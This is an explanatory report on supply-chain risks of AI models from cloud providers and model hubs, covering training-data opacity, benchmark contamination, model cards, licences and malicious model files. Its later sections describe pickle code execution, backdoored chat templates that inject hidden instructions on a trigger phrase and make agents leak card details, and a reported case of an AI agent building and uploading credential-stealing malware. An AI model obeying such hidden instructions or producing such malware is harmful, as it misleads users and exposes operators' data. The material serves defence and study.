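# Supply-chain risks of AI models taken from cloud providers and model hubs

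## How a third-party model reaches the organisation that uses it

The supply chain of an AI model consists of the training data, the training itself, the companies that copy, compress or resell the model, and the machines it finally runs on. Most organisations that use AI are at the end of this chain. A bank or a hospital, for example, seldom trains a large model. It buys access to one over the internet or downloads one, then builds a product or process around it. The risks come from what the organisation cannot see, above all the training data, and from what it cannot control, such as a supplier's decision to change or withdraw the model.

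The organisation that trained a model is its developer, and the organisation that uses the model in its own product or process is the operator. Operators often access the model through a provider, a company that sells access to it over the internet, though some developers sell access themselves.

How common the arrangement is depends on which uses of AI are counted. The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that a third of the AI uses in British finance were third-party implementations. The share was 17% in 2022, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, which also reports that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. The Bank and FCA survey covered all kinds of AI, and only 17% of the uses involved large general-purpose models, so the third-party share for those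 models alone is probably higher. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British technology company Plexal and the Oxford research centre GCSCC, 78% of workshop participants reported a limited or partial view of their own AI supply chain. The supporting survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations.

### From training data to product

A developer begins by collecting text, images or recordings, much of it from the web. It removes duplicates, filters out unwanted material, and decides how heavily to draw on each source. The industry guide *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, gives the example of a mix of 80% high-confidence sources, 15% trusted news and 5% forums. Training then adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the data well. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, and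 a large model has billions of them.

The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, often by rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters preferred. Developers usually produce several candidate versions, test them and release one.

A developer can release a model as closed, keeping the weights on servers it controls and selling access, or as open-weight, publishing the weights for anyone to download. Other people then modify the published weights. The model they start from is the base model, and the results are its derivatives. Someone may fine-tune a base model for legal work, merge it with another model by combining the two sets of weights, or distil it, which means training a smaller model to imitate its answers. Very often the change is quantization, which means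 storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model is smaller and cheaper to run. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a laptop.

Much of this copying takes place on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, where anyone can download models and almost anyone can upload them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from the hub. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025. Downloads are a rough proxy for use, even though the researchers filtered out much of the automatic traffic. Still, many operators must be running files that the model's developer did not produce.

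Tracing such a file back to its origin is hard. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent in a tag, and *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people adopt open models, relies on that tag to count derivatives. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, followed links of this kind from 3,859 applications to 109,211 models, 42.8% of which depended on other models. Because the researchers found most of these models by following fine-tuning links, the share may not hold for the hub as a whole. Only 2,008 of the applications listed the models they used, and only 308 mentioned a dataset. For the rest of the lineage, the researchers relied on what uploaders had chosen to write, which falls well short of provenance, a checkable record of where a model came from and what people did to it.

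### Four routes to the operator

The most direct route is the developer's own API, an interface through which the operator's software sends a request to the developer's servers and receives the answer. The weights never leave those servers. Each request names either a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, or an alias, which the provider can later point at a different snapshot. Even a fixed name may cover more than one model. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, describe OpenAI's GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. They also found that OpenAI has published less research detail about its newer models than about GPT-3 and GPT-4.

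Many firms prefer to buy the same models through a cloud platform they already use. Microsoft, which sells such a platform, argues that company AI projects stall more often over "procurement, governance, networking, and data" than over model quality, and that an existing cloud account settles most of these problems. Platforms differ in who runs the service. On Microsoft's platform, Foundry, Anthropic runs the service for its Claude models, and the operator can choose to have them hosted on Microsoft's Azure machines or on Anthropic's own infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, the Azure-hosted version lacks some features, including code execution, and the newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, is available only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic's retirement schedule applies to both versions. On Bedrock, the platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS runs the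 service itself. According to AWS's *Data protection*, it copies the model developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter.

Such differences also exist between individual models. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only the traffic that an automatic classifier flags. That rule does not apply to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. An operator that switches models within one cloud account may therefore change who holds its customers' data and for how long.

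Operators can also get models through independent inference hosts. Inference means running a trained model to get answers, and an inference host runs models that other organisations trained. Cloud platforms do this too, but independent hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI specialise in it. They load open-weight models onto their own servers and charge by the amount of text processed. The operator can use an open-weight model without buying the expensive chips needed to run it, and can often find the same model at several competing hosts. The host decides how to run the model, including at what precision to store the weights.

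Finally, the operator can download the model from a hub and run it on its own or rented machines. This seems to be the exception among organisations that build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in real use, and 17 relied on closed models. The other three used open models for reasons such as a workload so heavy that paying per request would have cost too much, or rules against sharing sensitive data.

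### What a download contains

A downloaded model is a folder of files, or sometimes a single file that bundles them. The weights, stored in a format such as safetensors, GGUF or ONNX, take up nearly all the space. A configuration file lists the number and size of the model's layers so that standard software can put the weights in the right places. The tokenizer splits text into the numbered pieces that the model processes. The chat template, a small script, turns a conversation into the text the model receives, with markers for who is speaking. A change to the tokenizer or the template can change the model's answers even if the weights stay the same. Most packages also include a licence and a model card that describes the model. Some include program code, usually because the model has an unusual design. This code runs on the operator's machine and carries the same risks as any other code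 from an unknown source.

A model package usually omits the training data and the training code. It also normally has no record of which versions the developer tried and discarded, or why. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest for training data that lists the exact version and origin of every source, a checksum (a short fingerprint that exposes any alteration), the amount of text used, and each cleaning step. A typical downloaded model comes with nothing comparable.

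Most downloadable models are only open-weight, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, although people often call them all "open source". The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but not the data or the training code. Meta's Llama models are an example. A fully open model comes with weights, data and code, and has no restrictions on use. BLOOM, from the BigScience research project, comes close, with public weights, data and code but a licence that restricts use.

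Longpre and colleagues found a trend away from full openness, with models whose training data was disclosed and available falling from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. The cause makes little difference to an operator choosing a model today, but part of the fall may reflect a change in what people download. Small models for classifying and searching text dominated the hub in the earlier years, and large text generators have since become more popular.

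| Route | Can the operator inspect the weights? | Can it see the training data? | Can it freeze the version? | Can it keep running if the supplier stops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | No | No | Until the developer retires the snapshot | No |
| Cloud platform | Closed model: no. Open-weight model: the published copy only | Only for a fully open model | Until the platform or the developer retires the version | Closed model: no. Open-weight model: yes, after a move |
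| Independent inference host | The published copy, but not the one on the host's servers | Only for a fully open model | As far as the host allows | Yes, after a move to another host or to its own machines |
| Download from a hub | Yes | Only for a fully open model | Yes, by keeping a copy | Yes, on machines it controls |

A "yes" in the first column means the operator can inspect the model only in limited ways. An operator can check a file of eight billion numbers for alterations and run experiments on it, but nobody can read it the way a programmer reads source code.

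### An insurer with two models

Suppose a mid-sized European insurer sorts its incoming claims with two models. The first, a small open-weight model, extracts dates, amounts and diagnoses from invoices and medical reports, and removes names. The insurer runs it on its own server because the reports contain health data. The model file came from a hub. A company trained the base model, a stranger fine-tuned it on invoices, and somebody else quantized the result to 4 bits.

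The second is a large closed model that the insurer rents through a cloud platform. It receives the extracted facts and the policy wording, and puts each claim into one of four queues: pay, ask for more documents, send to a claims handler, or refer to the fraud team. Staff review every refusal. Claims under €500 in the pay queue go straight to payment.

The insurer is invented, but most of its details are common in practice. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI and that they relied heavily on outside providers. Internal tools, such as those that extract data from invoices and medical reports, made up 64% of the uses. Most of the insurers were still at the proof-of-concept stage, so one that lets a model release payments is ahead of most. Its combination of an outside model and in-house software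 is also typical. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the findings, reports that insurers like to develop their own applications for core processes on top of third-party or open-source models.

### Why operators seldom retrain or test

For an operator, retraining nearly always means fine-tuning. The insurer might train its downloaded model further on ten thousand of its own invoices. It can sometimes do the same with a rented model. AWS makes a private copy of a model for each customer that tunes it on Bedrock, according to *Design AI responsibly with built-in safety and guardrails*. A cheaper alternative is retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to each request without changing the model's weights. DLA Piper reports that 38% of the surveyed insurers use retrieval, 21% fine-tune, and 27% do neither.

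Evaluation means measuring how well a model does a job. For a stricter evaluation, the operator assembles a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known right answers, and scores the model on it before use and after every change. The insurer's benchmark might be a thousand old claims, each labelled with the queue an experienced handler would have chosen.

Pan and colleagues found that 14 of the 20 teams they studied used models without any retraining, and 15 worked without a benchmark. Teams that did not retrain mentioned the effort involved and the prospect of repeating it every time the provider released a new version. Two said that the model was already good enough. Benchmarks were scarce because regulated fields have little public data to build them from, and some teams had spent months collecting and labelling private data. A shared benchmark made no sense where each client had a different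 set-up.

These teams checked their systems by comparing variants on live users, collecting complaints and having experts read the answers. Of the 31 people who answered a question in a wider survey, 74% relied on human review, though the sample leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of product teams, describes a similar reliance on developers' intuition, user feedback and expert judgement. Such checks catch errors that show up in everyday work but are much less likely to reveal behaviour that appears only on rare inputs.

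Haste and a lack of skilled staff are also factors. The insurers in EIOPA's survey named the skills shortage among their main obstacles, and quick deployment is a large part of what cloud platforms sell. Trust in the developer probably matters too, though it is harder to document. A small team at an insurer may reasonably doubt that it could add much to the pages of test results a developer publishes. But those results cover the developer's own release on general tasks, so they don't show how well a 4-bit derivative made by someone else performs on dental invoices.

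Corrections also come late in insurance. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues automates insurance approval paperwork and learns of mistakes only through their consequences, such as a patient's delayed approval or a financial loss. Similarly, if the hypothetical insurer's hosted model sends a valid claim to the fraud team, the first sign of the mistake may be a customer's complaint several weeks later.

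## What cannot be known without the training data

Most of what the hypothetical insurer would like to know about its two models depends on the training data. It would ask whether the data contained the questions behind the published test scores, and whether it included enough Portuguese or enough dental invoices, for example. It would also want to know whether the data contained personal or copyrighted text that the models might reproduce, whether somebody had planted material in it, and how much of it other AI models wrote. The insurer could look much of this up in a copy of the data, but with only the weights or an API, it would have to experiment on the finished models and guess.

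### What survives training

Most of a model's training text cannot be recovered from its weights. Each passage changes billions of weights very slightly during training, and later passages partly undo the effect of earlier ones. The weights are also far smaller than the text, which can run to tens of terabytes. Some passages can still be extracted word for word, usually because they occurred many times in the data. If a model outputs a page of a novel or somebody's home address, the operator has good evidence that the text was in the training data. Failure to extract a passage does not show that it was absent, because the operator may not have found the right prompt.

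Language coverage is hard to judge from tests. A test can show that a model reads Portuguese invoices well, but not whether it learned from Portuguese medical paperwork or relied on Brazilian news and English invoices, so the operator has little idea which untested documents will cause trouble. It is also hard to tell whether a model was trained on another model's outputs. If a chatbot introduces itself by a competitor's name, its training data may include the competitor's answers or just web pages about the competitor. Poisoned training data can also leave behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input appears.

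### How leaked questions inflate a score

Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when its test questions get into the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common ways this happens. Web crawlers pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that repeat the questions. Fine-tuning datasets include questions and answers similar to those in the benchmark. Some developers also add test questions on purpose to climb a leaderboard.

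Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 200 of them leaked into the training data. The model answers 95% of the leaked questions correctly and 60% of the others, for a total of 190 + 480 = 670 correct answers, and the developer publishes a score of 67%. On fresh questions of the same difficulty, the model would score 60%. The published score is 7 percentage points higher because 20% of the questions leaked and the model is 35 points more accurate on those. A competitor with clean data and a score of 64% would rank three points below this model, even though it would score four points higher on fresh questions.

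An operator cannot tell from a benchmark score alone whether the model saw some of the questions during training. A score of 67% could come from a model that saw none of them, or from one that saw half, answers 95% of those correctly, and gets only 39% of the rest right. With the training data, the operator could find the leaked questions and score the remainder separately.

### Contamination in open and closed models

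Even that correction may fall short. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for training examples that pose the same task as a test question in different words, or that teach its solution. They could do this because the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the model they chose, Olmo 3, with its training data. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes. They used software to find the passages closest in meaning to each test question, then had another AI model judge whether the closest ones were true duplicates.

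Every question in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. The MBPP result is less surprising than it sounds, since any large collection of code will contain basic functions, such as one that flattens a nested list. The fine-tuning data also included verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team reports results. The team has since fixed this mistake.

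Developers filter test questions out of their training data, mostly by searching for matching strings. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published filters and ran them on the duplicates they had confirmed. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

The reworded copies can also raise scores on questions that never leaked. The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items were duplicates of this kind. When they fine-tuned models on data containing the same proportion of artificial duplicates from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy on other MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. In the worked example, scores on the 800 unleaked questions might therefore be inflated too. The size of the effect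 is uncertain because it varied between benchmarks and the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the text it searched.

For closed models, evidence about the training data comes from what the models can be made to repeat. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, and until this year it was a standard way to compare coding models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each bug. All three reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the problem description for some bugs. Given only a bug's ID, the Gemini model supplied a changed line of code and its line number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. It gave no estimate of how many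 of the 500 bugs had leaked, so nobody can correct the old scores.

### How reliable outside tests are

A simpler test gives the model the first part of a benchmark question and checks whether it completes the rest word for word. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) cites an earlier result in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was given the first 60% of each problem in a well-known set of 500 maths problems and reproduced the rest of 54.6% of them. It could do this for almost no problems published after its training.

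Anand measured this test's false alarm rate using seven models and 60 recent competition problems that the models should not have seen. When the models read 80% of a problem, they completed 8.6% of the problems exactly, often because only a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" remained. When they read 40% or 60%, they completed none exactly. A looser standard that accepts near matches still gave a false alarm rate of 2.1% when the models read 60%.

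Missed contamination is harder to count and matters more to anyone who downloads derivatives. DeepSeek made one of the seven models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and this derivative completed only 2.6% of the 500 problems exactly. Fine-tuning may have removed the model's ability to reproduce the problems' wording while preserving the advantage of having trained on them. Anand calls the result consistent with missed contamination but not proof of it. Either way, an operator that tested only the derivative would have had little reason to suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was contaminated.

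Membership inference is a broader family of methods that try to tell whether a given text was in the training data, usually from how predictable it is to the model. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang et al., 2026) compared 18 such methods on Olmo 2, whose training data is public, so every answer could be checked. It matched the training texts and the other texts in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. Given one text of each kind, the best method would rank them correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The 15 methods that need no labelled examples averaged 58%.

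The more effective methods averaged 86% on purpose-built maths datasets and 59% on everything else. An insurer asking about Portuguese medical reports would be closer to the second case. It would also need the model's probabilities for each word, which many APIs do not supply. Two methods that rely on prompting alone did no better than chance.

These methods also become unreliable when the two groups of text differ in some way other than whether the model was trained on them. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the groups, some results moved by as much as 42 points, in either direction. A method that seems to recognise training data may only be distinguishing old text from new. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) makes a related objection to using such results in court. Nobody can work out how often a test wrongly identifies text as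 training data without knowing how the model would have behaved without that text, which is normally unknown. The paper allows three exceptions: random marker strings that the owner planted in the text beforehand, watermarked data, and cases where someone gets the model to reproduce the text.

A clean result can also mean that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rule of thumb for the number of questions an auditor has to check:

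n ≈ (2.49 / (α × e))²

Here α is the leaked share of the benchmark, and e is the gap between the average test scores of seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations. The formula is for an 80% chance of catching the leak with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If e is 0.5, catching a 20% leak takes about 620 questions, and catching a 5% leak takes about 9,900. This auditor would probably catch the 20% leak in the example's 1,000-question benchmark, but would usually miss a 5% leak.

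The formula is only a rough guide. In direct trials it missed its target in all nine cases, mostly at small sample sizes. It also needs a value for e, which an auditor can estimate only with some questions known to be in the training data and others known not to be. Shihab and colleagues also cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 contamination verdicts (60%) were correct.

### Model cards

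The model card is the obvious place to look for information about the training data, but the uploader writes it and may leave out almost anything. According to *What's documented in AI?* (2024), only 42.8% of the roughly 75,000 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 had a card, although those models drew 90.5% of the downloads. Coverage of technical matters was better in a more recent sample of 100 cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), where over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics.

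In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that sort text into positive, negative and neutral, testing the models as well as reading their cards. Four people checked each card against the 39 items in Hugging Face's template. About 68% of the cards had nothing on the training data, 85% had nothing on the training procedure, and 96% had nothing on bias, risks and limitations. For 23% of the models, the documentation did not make clear which output meant "positive" and which meant "negative".

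About 60% of the cards reported no performance score. The researchers ran the models that had a usable score on three standard datasets, and about 88% did worse than their cards reported. The paper's conclusion that model developers overstate performance is too strong, because few cards identified the test data. The researchers had to use substitutes, and almost any small classifier does worse on unfamiliar text. The comparison also covers only around a quarter of the 500 models, because the rest had missing or unusable scores.

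The study does show that the score on a model's card is a poor predictor of its performance on new data. On 1,000 freshly collected Reddit comments, the models' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.41, compared with an average of 0.74 on their cards. Some of that gap must come from the comments, since the human labellers often disagreed about them.

A typical download probably comes with a better model card than these percentages imply. The top 100 models accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads, and Kadasi and colleagues found that popular models were better documented. But documentation quality was only weakly related to performance.

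### What the large developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scorecard for large developers, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may come from changes to the questions, since 55 were new and several of the old ones were stricter than before.

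Training data was the weakest area. Five of the criteria cover its properties: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether it is described well enough for someone to rebuild it. Companies met 15% of these on average, and eight of the 13 met none. Another twelve criteria cover how companies acquired the data, and companies met 31% of those on average.

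| Company and model | Data properties (5 questions) | Data acquisition (12 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 40% | 58% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 20% | 33% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 20% | 17% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 17% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 0% | 92% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 33% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0% | 25% |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 0% | 17% |
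| OpenAI, o3 | 0% | 8% |
| Midjourney, Mistral and xAI | 0% | 0% |

Publishing the weights made little difference to how much companies disclosed about their training data. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all publish theirs, and each earned only one point on data properties, for disclosing the size of the dataset. Seven companies disclosed which other models theirs derived from, which partly answers the question about other models' outputs. No company, IBM included, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the benchmarks it reported. The developers have since replaced most of the models in the table, so the scores are a better guide to company habits than to any model now on sale.

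### Models released with their data

A few developers publish the data from every stage of training. Shi and colleagues chose Olmo 2 because, of the open models they considered, only Olmo 2 and 3 came with all of this data. Researchers can then answer questions about the data by searching it. Anand searched Olmo 2's training text for a 15-word stretch from the middle of each of the 500 maths problems. Of the 346 problems long enough for this, 183 had a match.

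The search also showed that the completion test had picked up very little. Anand used Olmo 2's training text as a stand-in for Olmo 3's and found 28 problems in ordinary web pages. The looser version of the test flagged one of them. It also flagged 16 of the 163 problems that were in neither of the two collections searched.

Ai2 also offers OLMoTrace, a tool that marks the passages in a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. If a model gave the insurer's staff a wrong rule about dental cover, they could check whether the wording appears on an outdated web page. They could also see whether an answer copied somebody's text or included a real person's details. A match shows only that the passage was in the training data, since a common phrase may occur in thousands of documents and the model might have produced it anyway.

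The ZebraLogic leak shows that published training data can still be contaminated. Because the data was public, outsiders were able to find the leak and Ai2 was able to repair it. If a closed model had been trained on the same puzzles, outsiders could only have used the tests described above to look for them.

### Why developers withhold data, and what could replace it

Developers usually cite competition as a reason for withholding training data. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave the competitive landscape and safety as its reasons for publishing nothing about how it built the dataset. The choice and mix of data account for much of the difference between models, so the competitive concern is serious. Privacy is another reason, because publishing a web crawl would republish the personal details in it.

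Legal risk may be the main reason developers withhold details of their training data. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one of them. A list of sources gives potential plaintiffs useful evidence. Still, Wan and colleagues argue that such pressures cannot explain gaps in openness as wide as the one between IBM and Mistral, and that companies largely choose how open to be. Openness may be easier for IBM because it sells mainly to businesses, and such companies generally scored higher.

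None of these reasons rules out a summary of the training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish one, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The template covers the main datasets, the kinds of data and, for text scraped from the web, the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers do not have to list individual pages or works, or report any overlap with benchmarks. The insurer might learn that its model was trained on a large Portuguese news site, but it would not learn about the small clinics' websites where the invoices and personal details are more likely to be, because these fall outside the top 10%.

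A trusted auditor could answer more by searching the data for an operator's test questions under a confidentiality agreement. Reporting only the percentage found would give away little to competitors and leave personal data where it is. But the auditor would have to trust that the developer had handed over the data it used. Searching for reworded questions also takes a lot of computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight high-end chips for their 260 gigabytes. A court could still demand the findings, so an audit would not remove the legal worry. Such access is currently rare. At most two of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed that any outsider had direct access to their data.

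| Question | Tests from outside | Public summary | Auditor with access to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the test questions leak? | Sometimes, if the wording survived | No | Exact copies, yes; reworded ones, in part |
| Are the operator's languages and documents represented? | Shows performance only on the cases tested | Main languages and large sources | Yes |
| Is there personal or copyrighted material? | Only what the model can be made to recite | Large sources only | Largely |
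| Did anyone tamper with the data? | Rarely | No | Sometimes, if the auditor knows what to look for |
| Which other models' outputs does it contain? | Hints | Models the developer used to generate data | The same, plus some AI-written web text |

### Missing and wrong licences

An operator also needs to know whether it may use a model, which can depend on several licences. The base model has one, each fine-tuning dataset may have another, and the person who uploads the derivative chooses a third. If somebody fine-tunes a model on data licensed for research only and labels the result free for any use, the label does not cancel the dataset's terms. Many countries have not settled how far a dataset's licence binds the users of a model trained on it, so an operator cannot assume it is either safe or in breach.

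Records for models and datasets are often incomplete or wrong. Kadasi and colleagues found that about 81% of the model cards they checked lacked the details that belong in the section on developer, licence and parent model. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of academic and industry researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of them, and that over half of the licences they did give were wrong.

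A dataset can also become unavailable after a model has been trained on it. One of the three datasets that Kadasi and colleagues used was a collection of Amazon reviews, and they had to find another copy because the official one was no longer available. Hugging Face listed 152 models trained on that dataset. An operator of one of these models can no longer check the dataset's terms at the original source.

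## How a downloaded model can run hostile code or turn out to be a fake

Downloaded model files can also put an operator at risk. Some can run a program on the operator's machine as soon as software opens them. Others include a script that secretly changes the text the model receives, and some uploads with a famous model's name contain no model. The hypothetical insurer's rented model poses no such danger to the insurer's server, because the files stay on the cloud platform. Its downloaded invoice model might, because two strangers modified it after the original developer released it, and either of them could have added something harmful.

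### Files that run code when opened

Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving objects to a file, and PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building models, relies on it. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Most of the instructions do routine work, such as creating a list and filling it with numbers. Others import a function and call it. Legitimate models need these instructions to rebuild their more complicated parts, but an attacker can use them to call a function that runs operating-system commands. The command runs while the model is loading, with all the permissions of the program that opened the file.

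Safetensors, a format that stores only weights, has no such instructions, and neither does GGUF, the usual format for quantized models. But pickle is still in use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories, the folders that hold a model's files on the hub. All of them had appeared in the year to June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. The study found pickle in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

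Hugging Face checks pickle files with a scanner that reads the instructions without executing them and reports any that look dangerous. Attacks are hard to identify this way because harmless models can use the same functions. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on 706 harmless files. PickleScan, the one Hugging Face uses, raised a false alarm on 177 of them, or 25%. Fickling flagged nearly all of them. ModelScan flagged only about 4%, but it failed to read around 30%. It also missed every example of an attack that disguises which function the file will call. None of the three could scan a set of malicious files packaged so that model-loading software could find the pickle but scanners could not.

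All 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in these popular repositories were among the 706, so all of those labels were false alarms. An operator that sees many such warnings will probably learn to ignore them. The team's own scanner raised false alarms on only 0.7% of harmless files and missed none of the 92 malicious ones, but the team had built the benchmark itself.

A model hub may flag a malicious model without removing it. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes an upload whose files, when opened, searched the machine for sensitive information and contacted an outside server. Hugging Face had flagged the upload as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

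A stricter defence is a restricted loader, which opens the pickle file but blocks the import of any function that is not on an approved list. PyTorch has one that loads only weights and simple data. However, harmless models may need functions outside the list. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which another restricted loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models.

Avoiding pickle does not remove the risk, because some other formats also describe more than weights. A complete model file has to describe how to build the model, and the loader has to separate the safe parts of that description from the unsafe ones. Safetensors avoids this problem by leaving the description out. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found six previously unreported flaws in tools that advertise secure loading of complete models.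 Each flaw let a model file run any code the attacker chose. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, another popular library. In a survey by the same team, people who work with models tended to trust settings with names like "safe mode".

### Code that comes with the model

A repository can hold both a harmless safetensors file and a harmful Python file. When a model comes with its own code, its configuration file points to the Python files. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, executes them only if the operator turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting.

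In November 2026 the security company JFrog reported that an AI agent had carried out an attack of this kind. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account uploaded what looked like a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Its configuration file pointed to a program that steals passwords and access keys. Fourteen seconds later the program ran on the machine that had built it and posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. The leak showed that the agent was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

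Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model. It had no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had sent back data from a real victim. The attack was clumsy, but it suggests that producing malicious uploads now takes little human work.

The defence is to leave the setting off and choose models that run without it. If the operator needs a model with its own code, someone has to read that code first and then pin the reviewed version so that the uploader cannot swap in different code later.

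### Poisoned chat templates

A GGUF file stores the chat template alongside the weights, and the software that runs the model applies the template to every request. An attacker can add a few lines to a working model's template and upload the result without changing the weights. The added lines check the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If they find it, they insert an instruction that the user never sees at the top of the model's input, where the operator's instructions normally go.

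Modern software usually runs templates in a restricted environment, so the script itself cannot open files or start programs. This attack still works because the model carries out the instruction.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how well this works on 18 open-weight models from seven families. They ran each model with a clean and a poisoned template, both with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely", on 500 questions per combination. The hidden instruction in the poisoned template was to give plausible but wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the trigger was used with the poisoned template, and barely changed otherwise. The errors were hard to spot. For example, one model said that Nikola Tesla's father had originally wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

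A model can be expected to follow an instruction that appears to come from its operator, but it is worrying that so little prevented the attack. A second hidden instruction, to include the attacker's web link as a reference, worked about 90% of the time. The attack succeeded at similar rates in all four programs the team used to run models. The poisoned files also passed Hugging Face's scans, which look for malware and dangerous code but not for suspicious instructions to a model.

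Hidden instructions are more dangerous in agents, because agents can act on them. In one demonstration, an agent shopping in a mock online store sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials with the trigger, then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, hidden instructions succeeded 61% of the time with one model, 69% with another and 19% with a third. Defences against malicious text in emails or web pages mostly made no difference, because they filter incoming text and the template adds its instruction afterwards. One defence cut the attack's success rate on one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent could then no longer complete its ordinary tasks.

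The template checks the insurer's messages for the trigger phrase, and those messages include the text of invoices that claimants supply. A dishonest claimant who knew the phrase could print it on an invoice and make the model report a larger amount.

Unlike weights, a template is text that a person can read. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing it line by line with the one in the original developer's repository, where the added lines (fewer than ten in their attack) would stand out. They consider this impractical at scale, because many people change templates for good reasons, but an insurer with one downloaded model could do it in an afternoon. A hub could also review its templates. In April 2026 Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files with only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough to check. When Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a popular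 program for running models, neither promised a fix.

### The Malspark case

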